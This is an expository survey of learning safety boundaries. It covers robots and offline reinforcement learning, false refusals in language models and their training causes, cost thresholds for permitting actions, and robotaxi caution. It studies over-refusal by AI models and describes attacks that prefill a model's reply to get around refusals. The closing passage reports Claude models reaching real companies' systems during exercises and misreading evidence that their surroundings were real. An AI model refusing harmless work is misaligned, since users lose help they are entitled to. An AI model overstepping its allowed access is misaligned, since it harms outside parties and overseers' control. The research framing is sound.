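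Heim and colleagues tested the method on a continuous version of the spaceship and a simple model of a running robot. After 500 trials with the runner, the learned set was conservative but covered nearly the whole true set. About 40 of those trials (8%) ended in a fall. That many falls may be acceptable for a small robot, and they recommend the method only where failures are costly but not critical.

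### Running the deletion procedure on recorded data

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn the kernel from stored recordings, without new trials. The recordings include unsafe runs and mark each violation, so the method doesn't suit a learner that has only safe demonstrations.

It follows the deletion procedure, with a neural network in place of the exact check. In round *k*, the network estimates the probability *p̂*ₖ(*s*) that a recorded action in state *s* leads safely into the set from the previous round. The new set is

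$$\hat K_k = \big(\hat K_{k-1} \cap \{\, s : \hat p_k(s) \ge p_{\min} \,\}\big) \cup W_k.$$

*W*ₖ contains the recorded states that were followed by at least *k* safe steps. The method never deletes these states, whatever the network predicts, because a wrong deletion is permanent. It can also cause the method to delete states that depended on the deleted one in the next round. A doomed state kept by mistake in one round can still be deleted later.

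Wang and Zhang prove that this works if the system has no randomness and the network's errors are small enough. In the limit, the procedure then keeps no doomed states. It also never deletes states from a set if the recorded behavior, at every step, has at least a probability α of staying safely inside that set. With a threshold of 0.1 and errors of at most 0.03 in either direction, α must be at least 0.13.

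The threshold is most likely to wrongly remove states where only a rare action can maintain safety. If recorded drivers brake fully at the last possible moment only one time in fifty, the estimated probability there is about 0.02, and the threshold removes the state unless a recording protects it.

The method was nevertheless very accurate on a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle. Wang and Zhang compared it with FISOR, which learns from the same recordings, and FVI, which requires a model of the car's dynamics.

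| Method | Safe states wrongly forbidden | Doomed states wrongly permitted | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone viability learning | 0.62% | 0.42% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 5.52% | 0.00% | 84 s |
| FVI | 0.91% | 0.21% | 2,985 s |

The first column shows the lost safe behavior. Overreach is even smaller than the figures in the second column, at about 0.04% for the new method, because only about 9% of the test states were doomed. The recordings suited the task well. They contained 200,000 steps, many near the obstacle, and the steering was either random or at full lock, so the actions that save a car at the last moment were common in the data.

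On 17 robot and driving tasks, where the true kernel is unknown, Wang and Zhang compared rewards and violations instead. Their policies earned more reward on average than FISOR's and had fewer violations. FISOR's more cautious estimate of the kernel therefore didn't result in safer policies, although the two methods also choose actions differently.

Making the new method stricter had a similar effect on a task in which a drone flies in circles. Raising the threshold from 0.005 to 0.2 reduced both violations and reward. At 0.3, the reward fell further, but violations rose again.

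## Refusals that language models learn from examples

Researchers can count the safe states that a learned boundary forbids for a simulated car, because a solver can compute the car's viability kernel. Developers also teach language models limits by example, but they have no such reference to compare the results against. They collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal and train the model to reproduce the refusals. The model has to learn what the refused requests have in common from the examples, and it sometimes learns the wrong pattern.

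The result is a *false refusal*, the refusal of a harmless request. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives an example from Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. A user asked how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The model refused to advise on harming "any living being, including a Python process".

### Teaching refusal and counting false refusals

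The simplest way to teach refusal is supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on example answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that this training minimizes as

$$\alpha \sum_{\text{harmful } x} \ell(x, \text{refusal}) \;+\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless } x} \ell(x, \text{answer}).$$

The loss ℓ is large when the model gives the example response a low probability. The first sum therefore trains the model to refuse the harmful requests, the second trains it to answer the harmless ones, and α sets the balance between them. At α = 1 only the refusals count, and the model can minimize the loss by refusing everything. Safe demonstrations had a similar weakness, since their likelihood was highest when the learner forbade everything that had not been demonstrated.

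Two benchmarks from 2024 made false refusals easy to count. XSTest, by Paul Röttger and colleagues, has 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words or resemble dangerous requests, and 200 harmful counterparts. OR-Bench, by Justin Cui and colleagues, has 80,000 automatically generated harmless prompts in ten categories that models often refuse. It also has a subset of especially hard prompts, and a set of toxic prompts so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

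A model's lost safe behavior on that test is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. These prompts are written to resemble dangerous ones, so the share is much higher than it would be in ordinary use. Most studies measure the opposite error as the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Overreach is instead the share of the model's answers that are harmful, so it also depends on how many harmless requests the model answers.

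Refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. Xue and colleagues searched responses for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", while most of the other studies described here had a second language model classify each response. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when they use the same prompts.

### Where the comparison with a viability kernel fails

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes text generation in the same terms as the car. The language model is the policy, the state is the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The dynamics append that token to the text, so they are known exactly. One could define a failure set of texts in which the model has given harmful help.

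A language model can always decline a request without giving harmful help, so every request lies inside the viability kernel, the set of states from which the model can stay safe. The kernel therefore can't separate the requests a model should answer from those it should refuse. The regulation map, which lists the safe actions in each state, is a closer match for the boundary between answering and refusing. A false refusal amounts to leaving answering off that list when it is safe.

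A more serious problem is that nobody can compute the failure set for a language model. A car's position and speed determine whether it has hit a wall, but whether an answer is harmful depends on what the reader does with it and on what people count as harmful. People, or models used in their place, decide which prompts to label "harmless".

Al Hasan and Biswas measured how much the choice of judge matters by having two language models classify the same responses. Across the models they tested, the two judges' false-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, but their harmful-answer rates had a correlation of only 0.356. One judge found harmful content in 0.11% of the relevant responses from Llama 3.1 8B, and the other found it in 1.12%. Lost safe behavior is therefore fairly easy to measure once a benchmark has labelled a prompt harmless. Measurements of overreach are much less certain because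 the judges disagree about partial help and answers that come with warnings.

### Harmless wording that becomes a cue to refuse

A request for help with a fake testimonial video includes harmless elements, such as asking for help and making a video. Fine-tuning pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to treat the harmless elements as cues to refuse too. Xue and colleagues call these cues *refusal triggers*.

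Ordinary training examples may not prevent this, because they contain few harmless uses of rarer phrases. Suppose the training data contain 250 harmful requests and 22,000 ordinary ones, and the phrase "filing cabinet" occurs in two of the harmful requests and one of the ordinary ones. Two thirds of the examples with that phrase then end in a refusal. Common phrases such as "can you help me" predict very little, because they occur in so many ordinary requests.

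To test the idea, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. If GPT-4o declined to answer the cleaned-up version, they repeated this step. They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything, and gave it the cleaned-up requests.

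Before tuning, the model refused 3.63% of the cleaned-up requests. After tuning on harmful requests alone, it refused 100%. This is weak evidence for triggers, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything, and this one also refused 96% of loose paraphrases. The more informative test added ordinary requests to the tuning data, with α = 0.2. The model then refused 71.37% of the cleaned-up requests but only 45% of paraphrases that had lost several of the original details. It had refused hardly any of either before tuning, so the difference comes from the training.

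The model's internal activity was consistent with this. In a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned only on refusals, the harmless questions that the model refused were closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the questions it answered were.

If harmless wording causes the problem, the cleaned-up requests should also work well as training examples of requests to answer. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of them with about 22,000 ordinary requests from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

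| Test | Before tuning | With 22,000 ordinary requests | With 248 matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School math problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database queries refused | 0.8% | 99% | 5% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched requests worked far better, although there were only about one-ninetieth as many. A harmful request and its cleaned-up version share most of their wording, so the model has to rely on the differences to tell them apart. Similarly, rejected runs were most informative when they differed from a safe demonstration in a single unknown cell.

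Xue and colleagues' own figures show that, with their method, this model makes more false refusals than it did before tuning on all five harmless tests, although they write that the method brings false refusals below that level. A model that refuses 96% of school math problems would be unusable, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the problem in deployed systems.

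The remedy also made the model less safe, raising the share of harmful requests it answered from 1% to 8%. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched requests with looser paraphrases, that share fell to between 3% and 4%, but the share of general questions the model refused rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%.

### The opening of a refusal matters more than the reason

Triggers appear in the user's request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the requests fixed and varied the example responses. A typical refusal in the training data has a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by a reason. Kim and Kim separated the statement from the reason.

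In one study, researchers fine-tuned four base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. They compared three versions of the data, in which the responses to harmful requests contained a refusal statement and the reason for it, only the statement, or only the reason. A model trained only on reasons still refused harmful requests. When asked how to blow up a house, it explained that this is illegal and dangerous. It also gave instructions for blowing up a balloon, a request that the model trained on both statements and reasons refused.

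On XSTest, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the harmless prompts after training on both parts and 71% after training on reasons alone. It answered 2% of a set of malicious instructions after the first kind of training and 6% after the second. Kim and Kim also report recall and precision over all their test prompts. Lost safe behavior is 100% minus recall, and overreach is 100% minus precision.

| Response to harmful requests in training | Lost safe behavior | Overreach |
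|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 60% | 6% |
| Reason, then statement | 44% | 5% |
| Statement only | 54% | 7% |
| Reason only | 35% | 5% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 25% | 6% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 55% | 6% |
| One of 15 different statements, then reason | 45% | 6% |

Overreach barely changes, partly because a model that answers more harmless requests can also answer more harmful ones without raising the share of its answers that are harmful. The model trained on reasons that name the requested act answered 4% to 5% of harmful requests, up from 2% with the usual refusals. The model trained on reasons alone gave harmful answers to 20% of attacks designed to get around refusals, compared with 21% for the model trained on both parts.

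The thank-you row is the most revealing, because that opening doesn't refuse anything, yet it caused nearly as many false refusals as the apology. The false refusals seem to come from using a fixed opening only in responses to risky requests. The model can learn to produce that opening in response to a word or two in the request, and then it refuses. A specific reason, such as one about counterfeiting money, is harder to produce without taking in what the request is about.

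Kim and Kim tested for this effect directly by adding the refusal statement only to training requests that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts about shooting, such as photography questions, compared with 88% for a model trained on reasons alone. Its answers to prompts with "drug", "kill" and "steal" hardly changed. For "money", compliance fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the chosen word was any of the others, so most of that drop had another cause. Each percentage is based on only 50 prompts.

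Xue and colleagues show which parts of a request can trigger a refusal, and Kim and Kim show that the form of the response affects how easily the model learns to rely on those parts.

### Training a character instead of a refusal

Another approach makes refusals a small part of a broader set of examples. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, invented a kind, honest and capable character and had a large model answer questions as that character. Most of the questions came from personality tests and a survey of values, rewritten as everyday situations. The data also included 240 harmful requests, which the character declined by appealing to its principles. For comparison, Pang and colleagues built a standard training set of almost exactly the same length, with ordinary conversations and conventional refusals of the same 240 requests.

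After standard training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, fully complied with 56.8% of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts and fully refused 40.0%. After training on the character, it fully complied with 66.4%, or 24 more prompts, and fully refused 27.2%. Full compliance also rose on four of the five other models, by as much as 24 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B, and stayed about the same on the fifth.

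Despite this gain, attacks succeeded more often against the character version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct (3.53% of the time) than against the standard version (0.90%). The order reversed when the attacker wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure! Here is the answer you requested". These attacks succeeded 6.74% of the time against the standard version and 1.86% against the character version. If a model's caution lies mostly in its opening words, an attacker who writes those words removes most of that caution.

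Pang and colleagues did not run XSTest on the model before this training, so the 40% refusal rate can't be attributed to the training alone. Their results with smaller training sets also weaken the case for the character itself. Without the rewritten everyday situations, the character version complied with 44.0% of the prompts, slightly fewer than the 46.4% for a standard version of the same reduced size. A larger set of examples without refusals raised compliance for both methods, so adding more of them may be part of the remedy.

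### Starting safety training earlier

All of these experiments add refusals to a model that has already learned language from a large body of text, in a stage called pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, moved part of the safety training into that stage. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety material was harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. In some models, they also tagged harmful passages with a special token. They introduced the safety material at the start, after 20% of the training, or after 60%. Until then, and throughout the training of a fourth model, they used only text they considered safe.

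Models trained on the safety material earlier complied with more harmless requests. This may be because they also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in their internal representations, which could make them less reliant on surface cues. With ordinary text generation, however, models that first received the material 20% or 60% of the way through training were often the most resistant to harmful requests, so no single starting point was best on both measures.

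Starting earlier also meant using more safety material in total, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, whose instructions seldom resemble dangerous ones. XSTest would have been a harder test of where the boundary lay, because its safe prompts are worded like unsafe ones.

### Both errors across 21 models

Al Hasan and Biswas tested whether models that refuse more harmless requests also answer fewer harmful ones, as they would if false refusals were simply a side effect of making models safer. They used more than seven million responses to four benchmarks from 21 open-weight models. On OR-Bench, the two error rates were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.032.

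That figure depends heavily on Airavata, a Hindi model that refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts, almost four times as many as any other model, and still answered 11.7% of the toxic ones. Without it, the correlation in the published figures is about −0.4, which suggests a moderate trade-off, though 20 or so models are too few to be sure. Llama 3 8B, for example, refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts and answered 0.3% of the toxic ones, while a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refused 0.26% and answered 29.7%.

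Even so, a model can keep both kinds of error low. Qwen2.5 32B refused 0.17% of the harmless prompts and answered none of the toxic ones. Not all of Llama 3's refusals made it safer, either. Its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, refused only 3.7% of the harmless prompts, and its rate of toxic answers rose only from 0.30% to 0.46%. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that such tendencies are stable within model families, but a two-thirds drop in false refusals in one generation is large.

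The reported XSTest figures probably understate how often models refuse harmless prompts. They are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests that the number of false refusals was divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 harmless ones. Dividing by 250, as is usual, would raise Llama 3 8B's false-refusal rate from 4.2% to 7.6%.

The audit also found that models refused some harmless prompts because the prompts mentioned a particular group. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people in a benchmark on hate speech. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Refusal triggers would explain this, since harmful requests in safety training often name the groups they target. The models were less consistent in protecting people with disabilities. Airavata gave harmful answers to 9.0% of prompts about mental disability, its worst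 result for any group.

Most of the audited models date from 2023 to 2025, and none is among the leading systems of late 2026.

### Linear limits on a model's internal state

Fine-tuning leaves the safety boundary implicit in billions of weights. Chen and colleagues instead define one explicitly, using the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Their method, Safety Polytope, was inspired by the convex hull of demonstrated policies. Computing a hull is infeasible in thousands of dimensions, so the method builds the boundary from a fixed number of flat surfaces, fitted to examples labeled safe or unsafe.

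A small network first converts the model's internal state into a list of features, **f**. The state counts as safe if it satisfies every limit:

$$\phi_k^{\top} \mathbf{f} \le \xi_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Each φₖ is a direction in feature space, and ξₖ is the limit on how far the state may go in that direction. Training adds a penalty when a safe example breaks any limit or an unsafe example breaks none. Because the method also learns from unsafe examples, the permitted region can extend beyond what the safe examples cover, which the convex hull can't do. But it loses the hull's guarantee that everything inside is safe.

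When the model is about to leave the permitted region, the system looks for a small change to the model's internal state that brings it back, then lets the model choose the next token. Chen and colleagues tested this against nine kinds of attack.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, original | Attacks that succeed, with steering | Exam score, original | Exam score, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
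| Llama 2 7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

The exam is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Another of Chen and colleagues' tests suggests that the limits do block safe behavior, even though scores didn't change with steering. When the system replaced flagged tokens with "Sorry" instead of steering, Ministral's exam score fell to 28.5%, so the limits were evidently flagging a lot of harmless text. If every question with a flagged token counted as wrong, the system would have rejected more than half of the questions that the model could answer. Steering hides such errors when the adjustment is too small to change the answer. Under attack, however, steering sometimes made Ministral incoherent.

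The labels may cause some of the errors. In the attack experiments, Chen and colleagues labeled every token of a harmful response as unsafe, including the harmless ones. Counterfactual KKT, the method that uses hypothetical runs with higher rewards, had the same problem when it labeled whole runs as unsafe.

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) asked whether limits should be flat. If unsafe states cluster around certain directions, a cone around each direction might enclose them more tightly and leave more room for safe states. The researchers trained flat limits, cones and cylinders on the internal states of Qwen3.5-9B, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples in 14 categories of harm. The overreach in the last column is calculated from their error rates.

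| Shape of the limits | Safe examples forbidden | Unsafe examples permitted | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Cones, trained in three phases | 2.6% | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| Cylinders | 1.7% | 8.3% | 7.8% |

Flat limits lost the most safe behavior and had the least overreach. Cones were more accurate overall, at 95.3% against 94.0%, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape because the program rescaled the directions for cones and cylinders to a common length and left those for flat limits unscaled. Uehara and colleagues attribute part of the gap to this difference. The cylinder results support that explanation. In 27 of the 36 cylinders, the radius shrank to zero during training, which left only a pair of parallel flat limits. These boundaries were still more accurate than the ordinary flat limits, at 95.0%.

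In a separate test with 482 prompts, Uehara and colleagues added flat limits to Qwen2 1.5B. The limits raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 82.4% to 84.1% but lowered the share of helpful requests allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%. A conventional filter that reads the model's output blocked 83.0% of harmful requests and allowed 95.5% of helpful ones. The flat limits were about 330 times as fast to check, but in this test they blocked many more helpful requests for a small gain in safety.

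### Recovery when a user explains

A user whose harmless request is refused can explain its purpose and try again. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, measured how much this helps. They used 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose, such as asking how to impersonate a celebrity on social media for a marketing course. For each request, they listed the harmless information that would meet the user's need, with 18 items on average. They then simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models. In some, the user explained the purpose, while in others the user only objected, rephrased the request or made remarks such as "I see".

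The table gives the share of the checklist that five of the models covered.

| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at the start | Conversation with explanation | Conversation without explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 63% | 65% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 52% | 57% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 46% | 50% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 25% | 53% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31% | 71% | 75% | 50% |

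Across all 14 models, the first reply covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist. Stating the purpose at the start raised this to between about 25% and 72%, so the models could have provided much of the missing information in their first replies. Coverage was 37.0% to 75.2% after an explanation later in the conversation. Objecting without explaining raised coverage much less.

The conversations have an advantage over a single reply because an item counts if the model mentions it at any point, so the fairest comparison is between conversations with and without an explanation. GPT-5.4 scored about 23 percentage points higher in conversations with an explanation.

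It also made the replies riskier. Another model scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as harmful, and each conversation was given the score of its most harmful reply. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.4 on its first reply, 2.1 in conversations without an explanation and 2.7 in those with one. For Qwen3-Next-80B, which recovered the most information, the averages were 1.5, 3.3 and 3.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only to 2.1 with an explanation. Models that began more cautiously ended their conversations at levels of harm similar to the others.

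Every simulated user in these conversations had an honest purpose, so the benchmark can't measure how often the same explanation would help someone who is lying. An impersonator can also claim to be taking a marketing course. The model's state is the text so far, which can be identical for both users, even though the answer is harmless in one case and helps commit fraud in the other.

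## Weighing excess caution against overreach

When a marketing student and an impersonator send a language model the same words, its developer must decide whether answering is worth the risk. The same choice arises in any case that the demonstrations don't settle.

### The permission threshold

Suppose an action has a probability *p* of being harmful. Permitting it brings a benefit *B* if it is safe and does harm *H* if it isn't, while forbidding it brings neither. On average, permitting it is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*, which is positive when

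$$p < \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

The threshold is 50% if the harm equals the benefit, and 1 in 41, or 2.4%, if the harm is 40 times as large. As *H* grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero. The viability kernel corresponds to this extreme, since no reward can make up for entering a state from which failure is unavoidable.

Doctors use the mirror image of this rule to decide when to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* describes the original version, by Pauker and Kassirer, which compares the expected value of treating with that of not treating. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit to a sick patient and *H* the harm to a healthy one. *Rational decision making in medicine* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale, 2017) cites an estimate that the benefit of treating suspected tuberculosis is about 36 times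 the harm. By the formula, a doctor should treat at any probability above 2.7%.

In the medical version, *B* and *H* are both differences between two outcomes. The benefit of treatment is how much better a sick patient does with treatment than without it. *B* and *H* are also differences for a safety boundary, so the threshold depends on what happens when the system forbids an action.

### Two filters

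Suppose a language model receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Filter A refuses 5% of the harmless requests and misses 10 harmful ones. Filter B refuses 1% of the harmless requests but misses 20 harmful ones.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 495 | 99 |
| Harmful requests answered | 10 | 20 |
| Lost safe behavior | 5% | 1% |
| Overreach | 0.11% | 0.20% |
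| Share of refusals that were harmless | 85% | 55% |

Filter A prevents 10 more harms but causes 396 more false refusals. It is better only if one missed harm is worse than about 40 false refusals (396/10).

This is the same rule as the permission threshold, *B*/(*B* + *H*). If filter A refuses everything that filter B refuses, the two disagree on 406 requests, of which 10 (2.5%) are harmful. The threshold equals that share when the harm *H* is 39.6 times the benefit *B*.

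The break-even point also depends on who is asking. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful and the filters kept the same error rates, A would be justified only if one missed harm were at least as bad as about 400 false refusals. If half the requests were harmful, that threshold would fall to 0.4 false refusals. A filter that suits anonymous users may therefore be much too strict for a hospital's own staff.

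A developer can't determine how many false refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harm just by measuring the filters. Djulbegovic and colleagues give a medical example of this kind of tradeoff. For every 1,000 women over 50, ten years of annual mammograms prevent one death from breast cancer but cause 50 to 200 false alarms and 2 to 10 unnecessary breast removals. Women reasonably disagree about whether a small chance of avoiding death is worth those harms.

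### What the threshold leaves out

Some harms also end all the benefits that would have come later. Suppose a delivery robot earns one unit per trip and costs 500 units to replace. If its owner can replace it immediately, a trip is worth a risk of up to 1 in 501 that the robot falls into a river. If the owner can't replace it and it has 10,000 trips left, the acceptable risk drops to about 1 in 10,000. Small risks also add up. At 1% per trip, the robot has a 63% chance of falling into the river within 100 trips.

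A single decision depends only on the average value of *p*, so uncertainty about *p* doesn't affect it, but that uncertainty does matter when the same decision comes up repeatedly. Suppose there are 1,000 similar requests, and allowing each one gains 1 if it is harmless and loses 40 if it is harmful. The developer thinks it equally likely that 0.5% or 6% of them are harmful. The average is 3.25%, above the threshold of 2.4%, so the rule forbids all of them.

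Answering 100 of the requests first would lose 33 units on average, but the outcomes would usually show which share is right. If the developer then answers the rest only when at most two of the 100 answers did harm, the whole plan gains about 280 units on average, compared with zero for refusing everything. The plan would not work if the harm takes years to appear or is too serious to risk even once.

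The formula also adds up benefits and harms as if they fell on the same person. When a model answers a fraudster, the victim is usually someone who gained nothing from the answer. Excess caution can hurt bystanders too, as happened during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025.

The failure put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, "out of an abundance of caution". The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a backlog of requests caused delays that added to the congestion.

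SFMTA, the city's transport agency, described the effects in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to state regulators. The 829 Waymo cars in the area stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. One stalled car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late to a patient who had no part in any robotaxi ride. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo, mostly on hold. SFMTA warns that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power failure itself.

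### Mistakes that experience doesn't correct

People tend to discover overreach through accidents, but nobody sees the result of a safe action that a boundary forbids. A driver who always brakes early, for example, never finds out whether braking later would have worked.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) studied this kind of one-sided feedback under the name "apple tasting". Their learner accepts or rejects items one at a time and finds out the right answer only for those it accepts, much as a taster has to bite into an apple to judge it. They present a strategy for trading false acceptances against false rejections.

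Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions about many kinds of action, only one of which is safe. With full feedback, it could reject everything until the safe kind came up, learn from that one mistake and be right from then on. But with one-sided feedback, it learns nothing from rejecting the safe kind, so it could make the same mistake 10,000 times.

The system can avoid this by occasionally accepting an action at random. If it accepts with probability *q*, it expects at most 10,000*q* harmful trials, and about 1/*q* wrong rejections before it first tries the safe kind. The total,

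$$10{,}000\,q + \frac{1}{q},$$

is smallest at *q* = 1%, where it comes to 200 mistakes. For *T* decisions, the same calculation gives 2√*T*.

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) covers problems in which one of the learner's candidate rules is always right. It proves that with full feedback, the best learner's expected number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to *T*. One-sided feedback adds a third possibility, growth in proportion to √*T*. Some problems that a learner could master after a few mistakes with full feedback therefore keep producing mistakes for as long as it works on them. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives a method that doesn't choose its trials at random, and its mistakes grow only slightly faster than √*T*.

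In these results, a harmful trial and a lost opportunity count as equally bad. If a harmful trial in the example is 40 times as bad, the best rate of trials falls from 1% to 0.16%, and the system rejects the safe action about 630 times before trying it. If it is more than 2,500 times as bad, this strategy has a worse guarantee than never trying anything. So the more serious the possible harm, the longer it makes sense to leave excess caution uncorrected, unless the system can explore in steps already known to be safe.

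Stored data have the same gap, which statisticians call the selective-labels problem. A bank learns whether people would repay a loan only if it lends to them. Filter A's 10 harmful answers may eventually be discovered, but its records don't show what would have happened if it had answered the 585 requests it refused. If the developer assumes all those refusals were right and retrains the filter on them, 495 harmless requests become new examples of what to refuse.

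Language models partly avoid this problem because a refused request can still be read. In a random sample of 200 of Filter A's refusals, a reviewer would find about 169 harmless requests. Benchmarks rely on this kind of review to measure false-refusal rates, but the reviewer judges only the wording of a request, not what would have happened if the model had answered it.

### The freezing-robot problem

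Caution can leave a system with no permitted action, as happens with robots in crowds. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, found that once a robot's surroundings became complex enough, existing planners classified every path forward as unsafe and the robot stopped. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, points out that a workable path typically exists.

Suppose three people walk side by side toward a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide. Each takes up half a metre, so 2.5 metres are free. If the robot allows for each person drifting sideways at up to 0.3 metres per second, each could be anywhere in a strip 1.7 metres wide after two seconds. Together the three strips can cover the whole corridor, leaving no gap for the planner to find.

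*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) recounts the argument that a robot can freeze in a crowd even if it predicts exactly where each person will walk, because its planner doesn't account for people making room for one another. The discriminating kernel has this problem in an extreme form because it treats everyone else as an opponent. If pedestrians might be trying to collide with the robot, a crowded corridor may contain no safe state.

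In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, a planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one that did. The planner that modelled cooperation did about as well as human remote operators at nearly one person per square metre.

A recent simulation supports the same conclusion. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a robot to cross a 3-by-3-metre space with 11 to 16 pedestrians and tested it with up to 21. In the densest crowd, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 86% of runs and spent less than 1% of its time frozen. A rule-based planner succeeded in 75% of runs and froze more often, although it was given every pedestrian's exact position and speed.

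Part of the improvement came from relaxing a training penalty. The robot lost points for getting close to people, and in a dense crowd those penalties added up until standing still scored best. Scaling them down as the crowd grew raised the success rate from 80% to 86%. Training alone doesn't solve the problem, since two older learned methods succeeded in at most 12% of runs. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed rules, which real pedestrians may not do.

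Caution can hurt a robot's performance even when the robot doesn't stop completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the idea of freezing to milder cases at lower densities, such as a driverless car that creeps across an intersection.

### Cars that are too cautious and not cautious enough

In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), riders complained that robotaxis lost time by driving too conservatively, let other cars cut in, and often braked hard.

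A driving system can be too cautious in some situations and dangerous in others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 14 driving skills in simulation, and it passed six. It overreacted in 81% of test cases where a car cut in ahead of it, yet hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases where someone crossed away from a crosswalk. The test deliberately included many high-risk cases, so these percentages don't describe ordinary traffic. But in a separate simulation of whole trips, the system crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver.

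Two kinds of mistake the car made show why a wider safety margin wouldn't be enough. On one trip, the car had a green light but stopped in the middle of the intersection because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive on. On others, it had the right of way at a roundabout and failed to yield to drivers who were forcing their way in. More caution might have prevented the crashes at the roundabout but would have made needless stops more common. Reducing both kinds of mistake requires better predictions of what other drivers will do.

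Commercial systems are much safer but still overreach. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway on November 5, 2026. Another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, but on November 11 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and to corrections that proved insufficient.

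The regulator responded to this overreach within a week. Waymo, by contrast, had used its confirmation checks since its early deployment and began to revise them for its larger fleet only after the power failure exposed their drawbacks.

### When the system judges the risk itself

An AI agent that applies the permission threshold has to estimate *p*, and it may favor an estimate that lets it finish its task. Anthropic describes such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents, its Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real.

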